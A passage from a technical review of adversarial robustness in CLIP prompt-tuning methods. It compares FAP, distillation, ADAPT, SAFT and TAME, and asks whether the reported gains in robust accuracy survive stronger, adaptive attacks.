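Much of it probably came from preventing failed training runs. With the older loss, training sometimes stalled almost immediately. One baseline used this loss with separately tuned image and text prompts, and its results varied widely between runs on five of the 11 datasets. On OxfordPets, its clean accuracy averaged 60.7% with a standard deviation of 39 points. On the other six datasets, where its results were consistent, the baseline and FAP both averaged 36.2% robust accuracy, and FAP's clean accuracy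 was about one point lower.

When training covered all the classes, with 16 images per class, FAP beat a different baseline that used the older loss by 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Without EuroSAT, where the baseline was unstable, FAP was 1.1 points better on robust accuracy but 1.5 points worse on clean accuracy. That difference could easily be movement along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

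### Learning from another model's predictions

Distillation gives better evidence that the objective can raise robustness without such an exchange. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher" model. Luo and colleagues use two copies of standard CLIP. They train the teacher's prompts on unperturbed images, and train the student's prompts so that the student gives attacked images the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the originals. The teacher also adjusts its predictions slightly towards the student's, but only the student classifies test images.

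They compared this objective with ordinary adversarial prompt tuning for three kinds of prompt, using a ViT-B/16 encoder, 16 images per class and an attack limit of 1/255.

| Learned vectors in | Robust accuracy, true labels | Robust accuracy, distillation |
|---|---|---|
| text encoder | 3.86% | 4.11% |
| image encoder | 39.72% | 42.33% |
| both encoders | 43.78% | 48.38% |

With vectors in both encoders, clean accuracy rose too, from 70.98% to 75.73%. EuroSAT again accounts for most of the clean gain, since ordinary training reached only 36.0% on it, compared with 76.9% for distillation. Over the other ten datasets, distillation added 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.4 points of robust accuracy.

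On those ten datasets, robust accuracy also gains more than clean accuracy in log-odds (0.14 against 0.06) and in the share of errors removed (6% against 4%). Zhao and colleagues' ablation on Caltech101 showed nearly the same pattern when the number of prompts rose from one to eight. The two classifiers compared on the ten datasets use the same number and length of prompts, so a larger gain in robust accuracy isn't unique to richer class representations.

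The teacher's probabilities are richer training targets than a single correct label, because they record which classes an image resembles. Someone who favours the richness hypothesis could cite this in reply, but the trained classifier still compares each image with one text feature per class.

The table also shows that distillation adds only 0.25 points when the learned vectors are in the text encoder alone, and that most of the robustness comes from changing the image features. The comparison between AdvPT and fresh attacks is the training-objective experiment most relevant to class representations, because both methods leave the image encoder unchanged.

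### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates the training classes but has little to do with what defines them, so it stops working on other data. If prompts rely on shortcuts, robustness should fail to transfer to new classes, and discouraging shortcuts should restore robustness on those classes without a richer class representation.

Chen and colleagues proposed this explanation for why the loss under attack grew on unseen classes, but not on the training classes, during adversarial prompt tuning. The gap between the two groups appeared at every learning rate from 0.001 to 0.004 and for training lengths from 50 to 200 passes, so it doesn't depend on one particular setting.

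Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task with two features, the first meaningful and the second a shortcut. During training, the "bird" class is centred at (1.5, 3.0) and the "not bird" class at (−1.5, −3.0), with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each direction. The shortcut separates the classes twice as widely as the meaningful feature, so the model learns to rely on it more. For new classes, the shortcut changes sign, which puts "bird" at (1.5, −3.0) and "not bird" at (−1.5, 3.0). In their simulation, the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarial prompt tuning fell to 0% on the new classes.

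A classifier that uses only the first feature works for both groups, with a boundary 1.5 from each centre, or almost four standard deviations. Weighting the features by their class separation gives a wider margin of 3.35 on the training classes, but on the new ones each centre falls on the wrong side of the boundary, at a distance of 2.0. Using fewer features fixes this, as in the example by Tsipras and colleagues.

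However, the second classifier would also mislabel nearly all *unperturbed* inputs from the new classes, so the example explains why a classifier might fail on new classes but not why it would fail under attack in particular.

Chen and colleagues' method, ADAPT, tries to absorb the shortcuts in separate "decoy" prompts. Each training step attacks the images using the main prompt, then updates one of two decoys and the main prompt. The decoy learns to classify the attacked images while moving its text features away from those of the hand-written prompt. The main prompt minimises

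$$L=\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta,y)+\beta\,\|w-h\|_1+\gamma\cos^2(\bar w,\bar q)$$

Here $w$ denotes the main prompt's text features and $h$ the hand-written prompt's. The vectors $\bar w$ and $\bar q$ are the main prompt's and the decoy's text features, each averaged over classes. The second term keeps the main prompt close to the hand-written one. The third is smallest when $\bar w$ and $\bar q$ are at right angles. After training, ADAPT discards the decoys and classifies with one prompt.

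The table shows results at 4/255, averaged over the 11 datasets. Each method was trained on 16 images per class from half the classes, except the hand-written prompts, which were not tuned.

| Method | Training classes: clean | Training classes: robust | New classes: clean | New classes: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 44.51% | 14.62% | 42.16% | 16.14% |
| Adversarial prompt tuning | 58.62% | 27.40% | 30.13% | 10.96% |
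| ADAPT | 60.04% | 27.48% | 38.98% | 15.65% |
| ADAPT without the right-angle term | 60.19% | 27.56% | 37.52% | 13.16% |

On new classes, ADAPT scores 8.9 points higher than adversarial prompt tuning in clean accuracy and 4.7 points higher in robust accuracy. It stores no more at test time, so neither gain can come from a richer stored representation. ADAPT still does slightly worse on these classes than the hand-written prompts, so it reverses most but not all of the loss that tuning causes. The three methods rank in the same order on a larger image encoder.

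That harm affects clean accuracy about as much as robust accuracy. Relative to their starting values, adversarial prompt tuning lowers clean accuracy on new classes by 29% and robust accuracy by 32%. In log-odds, clean accuracy falls slightly more than robust accuracy (0.52 against 0.45), and ADAPT improves the two by nearly the same amount (0.39 and 0.41).

It is also unclear how much the decoys contribute. They affect the main prompt only through the right-angle term. Without that term, ADAPT still gains 7.4 of the 8.9 points of clean accuracy and 2.2 of the 4.7 points of robust accuracy, so that share of the gains comes from staying close to the hand-written prompt. In another ablation, Chen and colleagues removed the pool of decoys, and robust accuracy on new classes was 14.75%. Under their published algorithm, both ablations should train the main prompt in the same way, but the results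 differ by more than a point. Either the second ablation kept a single decoy, or results vary that much between runs.

Chen and colleagues' theorem also favours the hand-written prompt. It splits the image features into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$, and assumes that the hand-written text features contain no shortcut part. If they classify an image's meaningful part correctly by a margin $m$, the tuned prompt is also correct, whatever the shortcut part does, as long as

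$$m>2\,\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}+2B\,\varepsilon_{U}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the largest distance between a tuned text feature and its hand-written counterpart, and $\varepsilon_U$ is the length of the largest shortcut part in any tuned text feature. Both are zero if the hand-written prompt is left unchanged. The theorem therefore shows how to limit the damage from tuning, but gives no reason to expect tuning to improve on the hand-written prompt.

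Chen and colleagues looked for such a split in real images, using the texture dataset DTD. They learned a projection that picked out the part of each image feature most useful for the training classes, then classified this part and the remainder separately with the hand-written prompt. On the training classes, the selected part gave 37.3% clean and 15.7% robust accuracy, compared with 19.9% and 9.8% for the remainder. On new classes, the remainder did better, with 30.6% clean and 15.0% robust accuracy, compared with 22.5% and 10.7% for the selected part. Some image features seem to help only with the training classes, but again the pattern is the same for clean and robust accuracy.

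Shortcuts explain much less about results on training classes, and researchers have mostly used those classes to compare prompts of different richness. At 4/255, ADAPT raises robust accuracy on training classes by only 0.1 points over adversarial prompt tuning. At 1/255, it raises robust accuracy by 2.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points. When training includes one image from every class, the robust gain at 4/255 is 0.9 points.

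## Whether the attacks were strong enough

An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so a published robust accuracy is only an upper limit on what a determined attacker would leave. Clean accuracy has no such uncertainty. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the true robust accuracies of a simple and a richer classifier, and let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the amounts by which a weak attack overstates them. The measured gain is then

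$$\hat R_2-\hat R_1=(R_2-R_1)+(m_2-m_1)$$

If the attack is equally weak against both classifiers, the errors cancel. If the richer classifier is harder to attack without being more robust, $m_2$ is larger than $m_1$, and richness seems to help robustness more than it helps clean accuracy.

### How an attack can miss

An attack on CLIP pushes the image feature away from a text feature. If the attacker computes that text feature from "a photo of a" while the classifier uses learned prompts or descriptions, the attack may hardly affect the classifier's decision.

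An attack can also fail when harmful perturbations exist but the slope of the loss gives no useful direction for finding them. This is called gradient masking. The rounding step in Nakkiran's example is an extreme case. An attacker allowed to change each +1 or −1 by 1.5 could reverse all of them, but the slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no slope to follow.

Finally, some classifiers adjust themselves to each test image, and an attack can ignore that adjustment. Suppose a classifier fits its prompts $\varphi$ to the image before predicting. The loss then depends on the image $x$ both directly and through $\varphi(x)$, so its full slope is

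$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial \varphi}\,\frac{d\varphi}{dx}$$

An attacker who treats the prompts as fixed uses only the first term. An adaptive attack also needs the second term, which describes how changes to the image can make the classifier fit its prompts badly.

### Attacking through the wrong prompt

Li and colleagues attacked the same two classifiers in several ways. Both classifiers had prompts of 16 vectors, tuned on all the training data with perturbations limited to 4/255. The table shows averages over the 11 datasets.

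| Attack | Shared context | Class-specific context | Class-specific lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 55.0% | 59.4% | 4.5 |
| PGD on the classifier's own prompts | 24.8% | 27.1% | 2.3 |
| C&W | 22.2% | 24.7% | 2.5 |
| AutoAttack | 19.7% | 22.5% | 2.8 |
| PGD on "this is a photo of a" | 35.3% | 42.0% | 6.8 |
| PGD on a string of random letters | 37.9% | 44.2% | 6.3 |

C&W, which Carlini and Wagner published in 2017, attacks the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong score.

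When PGD targets the classifier's own prompts, class-specific context adds fewer percentage points to robust accuracy than to clean accuracy. When PGD targets a different prompt, the context appears to add more to robust accuracy, whether measured in points, log-odds, errors removed or relative growth. The same holds for all six other prompts that Li and colleagues tried. Testing these classifiers only with images attacked through a standard template would therefore have produced what looked like solid evidence that robustness needs richer prompts more than clean accuracy does.

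Measured in log-odds, class-specific context leads by 0.17 in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the strongest attack in the table, up from 0.12 under PGD. Its lead in clean accuracy is 0.18, so the two leads are about equal on this scale.

Li and colleagues checked for gradient masking by making perturbations with other prompts. If a learned prompt seemed robust only because it hid useful gradients, perturbations made with an ordinary prompt should have done more damage than those made with the learned prompt itself. They did less, which is evidence that the learned prompts weren't masking gradients. But all these attacks used gradients from the same image encoder, so masking there would have weakened them all. AutoAttack partly covers that possibility, since one of its four attacks doesn't use gradients.

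Adversarial training also works less well when the attacks target the wrong text. Li and colleagues trained class-specific prompts with 16 images per class. Robust accuracy was 11.1% when the training perturbations targeted "a photo of a" and 20.7% when they targeted the current prompts.

The experiment behind SAFT, Zhang and colleagues' method of training the image encoder on descriptions of each class, has the same weakness. Perturbations aimed at the usual template lowered an image's average similarity to a set of descriptions in only 64.8% of cases. A score that also compares separate crops of the image with descriptions fell in only 28.6% of cases, so by that score most images matched their class better after the attack.

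These percentages don't measure robust accuracy, because a classifier can still make a mistake if a wrong class's score rises more than the correct one's. They also don't show that a classifier using the richer scores would be robust, since nobody attacked those scores directly.

### SAFT under other attacks

The size of SAFT's advantage depends on the attack. The table shows averages over the 15 datasets not used for training, at a limit of 1/255. SAFT builds on TGA-ZSR, and PMG-AFT is another method for fine-tuning the image encoder.

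| Method | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.1% | 26.0% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.4% | 27.5% | 25.8% | 26.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.6% | 31.5% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| SAFT | 55.3% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 30.1% |

SAFT leads TGA-ZSR by 3.85 points under PGD, 7.51 under C&W and 1.17 under AutoAttack. C&W lowers the accuracy of the other three methods more than PGD does, but it is the weakest of the three attacks on SAFT. An attacker could use PGD or AutoAttack instead, so the 7.51-point lead reflects C&W's weakness against SAFT more than SAFT's robustness.

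A fairer comparison uses the lowest of the three accuracies for each method on each dataset. SAFT then averages 30.0% and TGA-ZSR 28.3%. SAFT's lead of 1.6 points is still larger than its 0.7-point lead in clean accuracy, but less than half its lead under PGD alone. On pet photographs, SAFT leads by 3.8 points under PGD but trails by 3.4 under AutoAttack.

Even these figures are uncertain, because AutoAttack sometimes appears weaker than PGD. Zhang and colleagues tested 64 combinations of method and dataset with both attacks, and in 11 of them accuracy was higher under AutoAttack. For PMG-AFT on ImageNet, accuracy was 19.2% under AutoAttack and 15.0% under PGD. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD, so a gap this large in the wrong direction suggests that the two tests differed in something besides the attack, such as the test images, the prompts or the model weights. Chance alone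 is unlikely to explain the gap, because accuracy would typically vary by only about half a point even on a random sample of 5,000 images, the number Li and colleagues used for AutoAttack on ImageNet. The 4.2-point gap is more than three times SAFT's lead under AutoAttack.

In SAFT's results for a larger CLIP model, the robust accuracy on three datasets (STL-10, OxfordPets and Flowers102) is identical to the clean accuracy to two decimal places, as if the attack had caused no errors. This is most likely a copying mistake, because the 15 printed robust accuracies average 55.7% and the printed average is 53.5%, whereas the clean accuracies match their printed average.

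### Prompts fitted to each test image

Among classifiers with several prompts, *TAME* has the largest reported difference between the gains in robust and clean accuracy. On a ViT-B/16 encoder with a perturbation limit of 1/255, average robust accuracy over 11 datasets rises from 25.7% to 51.6%, while clean accuracy rises only from 63.0% to 63.4%.

The method starts with five prompts, each with learned vectors in both the text encoder and the image encoder, and a router that weights the prompts for each image. Training on attacked ImageNet images sets the initial values of the prompts and router. For each test image, the classifier makes 255 randomly cropped and flipped copies. Counting the original, it keeps the 10% of these 256 versions on which its predictions are most confident. It takes one gradient step on the prompts and router, classifies the image, and resets them to their initial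 values before the next image.

The gradient step makes the average prediction more confident. It also moves the mean and variance of the image features in each layer towards reference values recorded on ImageNet. Other terms in the loss keep the five prompts distinct and all in use.

Richer class representations cannot explain the rise from 25.7% to 51.6%, because the two classifiers use the same five prompts and router and differ only in test-time adaptation. Adaptation also helps a version that has learned vectors only in the image encoder and uses ordinary hand-written prompts as class representations. It raises that version's robust accuracy from 22.4% to 45.3% and its clean accuracy from 64.4% to 64.6%. On ImageNet, most of the benefit in the five-prompt version comes from the term that matches image-feature statistics. That term alone gives 57.6% robust accuracy, compared with 30.5%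 for the confidence term alone and 61.7% for both.

Measuring what several prompts add requires comparing one prompt with five under the same adaptation. The results in *TAME* allow this comparison under four attacks. DI is an attack designed to transfer from one model to another.

| Prompts | Adapted to each image? | PGD | DI | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | no | 22.7% | 27.5% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
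| Five | no | 25.7% | 34.7% | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| One | yes | 48.1% | 50.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% |
| Five | yes | 51.6% | 50.9% | 55.0% | 54.1% |

Without adaptation, moving from one prompt to five raises measured robust accuracy by 3.0 points under PGD but lowers it by 6.4 points under AutoAttack. The same reversal occurs with a smaller encoder. PGD overstates the robustness of the five-prompt classifier by at least 14.9 points and that of the single-prompt classifier by at least 5.5. On pet photographs, accuracy with five prompts falls from 48.3% under PGD to 5.9% under AutoAttack, while accuracy with one prompt falls only from 43.6% to 35.3%. The router may make the gradients less useful to PGD, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

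With adaptation, the five-prompt classifier leads by 3.5 points under PGD and by 0.3 under AutoAttack. Much of the lead comes from ImageNet, which also supplied the training images and the reference values. Across the other ten datasets, the five-prompt classifier is about 0.2 points behind under AutoAttack.

A separate ImageNet test in *TAME* looks more favourable to richer class representations. Robust accuracy under PGD rises from 51.2% with one prompt to 61.7% with five, then falls to 59.7% with nine. *TAME* gives no clean accuracies for this test, so we can't tell whether the extra prompts help robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. The extra prompts also add learned vectors to the image encoder, so some of the gain may come from better image features.

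### Signs that the attacks ignored the adaptation

The attacker in *TAME* knows the model's architecture and parameters but perturbs the image before inference begins. The paper describes no attack that differentiates through the adaptation.

The accuracies also suggest that the attacks did not account for the adaptation. Without adaptation, C&W does the most damage to the five-prompt classifier, followed by AutoAttack, PGD and DI. With adaptation, the order is reversed. This makes sense if the attacks targeted the unadapted classifier. C&W in its usual form is designed to keep the perturbation small, so a modest adjustment of the prompts may cancel its effect. DI is designed to produce perturbations that also work on other models, and an adapted classifier is in effect another model. If each attack had targeted the adapted classifier, AutoAttack should have been at least as damaging as PGD.

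When the prompts keep adapting across attacked images without a reset, accuracy on ImageNet drops to 0.14%. Resetting them after every image stops the changes from accumulating, but an attacker might still find a perturbation that misleads a single adaptation step.

### Other test-time defences

Several other recent defences show large gains in robust accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy, even with fixed class representations. One of them, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds its own small perturbation to each incoming image to move the image's feature away from its original position. According to Liu and colleagues, TTC relies on attacked images being unusually stable under random noise, so moving one away from the wrong class takes a deliberately chosen perturbation.

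Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, made these pushes more varied by adding random directions and momentum, and left the text prompts unchanged. On 16 datasets at 4/255, their method raised robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 0.1% for ordinary CLIP to 31.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 58.3%. A method can therefore improve robust accuracy this much more than clean accuracy without changing the class representations.

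The method beat TTC by 9.8 points under PGD, 7.6 under C&W and 4.1 under AutoAttack. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed to get around them, but their main experiments don't test their own method against such an attack.

Hai, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness*, tested TTC with 100 PGD steps at the same limit. Over the seven datasets that both studies used, TTC averaged 7.0% robust accuracy, compared with 17.4% in the ten-step test. The extra steps may not explain the whole drop, since TTC's clean accuracy on pet photographs also differed, at 83.5% in the 100-step study and 60.7% in the ten-step study.

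Hai and colleagues' method fits a text prompt to each image using altered copies that preserve the most informative regions. With a ViT-B/32 encoder, it averages 40.3% robust and 58.6% clean accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 0.0% and 57.4% for ordinary CLIP. Their results for other attacks suggest that some may have been too weak. On flowers, accuracy is 53.4% under the single-step attack FGSM, but 54.7% and 58.2% under the multi-step attacks C&W and DeepFool. The same order appears on textures, and for an earlier prompt-tuning defence on both datasets. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer. If it had targeted the adapted classifier, accuracy would have been close to zero unless a limit on the perturbation had stopped the attack.

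Liu and colleagues specify a stronger attacker, who knows every component and attacks the whole pipeline. Such an attack can still be weak if the pipeline is random, as theirs is. Each attack step computes the slope for one random set of altered copies of the image, but the classifier then uses a different set. Averaging the slope over many sets fixes this. Under an attack that allowed for the randomness, their method had the 19.3% robust accuracy on textures mentioned earlier.

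### A minimum test

Someone who claims that robustness gains more from richness than clean accuracy does should at least meet these conditions:

1. The two classifiers differ only in the richness of their class representations. If one adapts to each test image, so does the other. The study reports clean and robust accuracy for both.
2. The attack targets each classifier's own class representations and includes the router, the adaptation and any other step that depends on the image. If a step is random, the attacker averages the slope over many draws.
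3. An image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack tried, including perturbations made against the simpler classifier. This prevents a richer classifier from gaining credit because one attack handles it badly.
4. The attacks pass basic checks. Accuracy falls towards zero as the perturbation limit grows, multi-step attacks do at least as much damage as single-step ones, and AutoAttack does at least as much as PGD.
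5. The robust gain remains larger than the clean gain after further attack steps and restarts have stopped lowering either classifier's robust accuracy.

Differentiating through an adaptation step can take a lot of memory, especially with 256 copies of each image. Rerunning the adaptation after every attack step and computing the gradient with the new prompts held fixed uses less memory. This still omits the part of the gradient that comes from the prompts changing with the image, but it attacks the prompts that the classifier will use. *TAME* reports that adaptation adds 0.17 seconds per image, so rerunning it 100 times would add about 17 seconds per image, or less than five hours for 1,000 images on one GPU.
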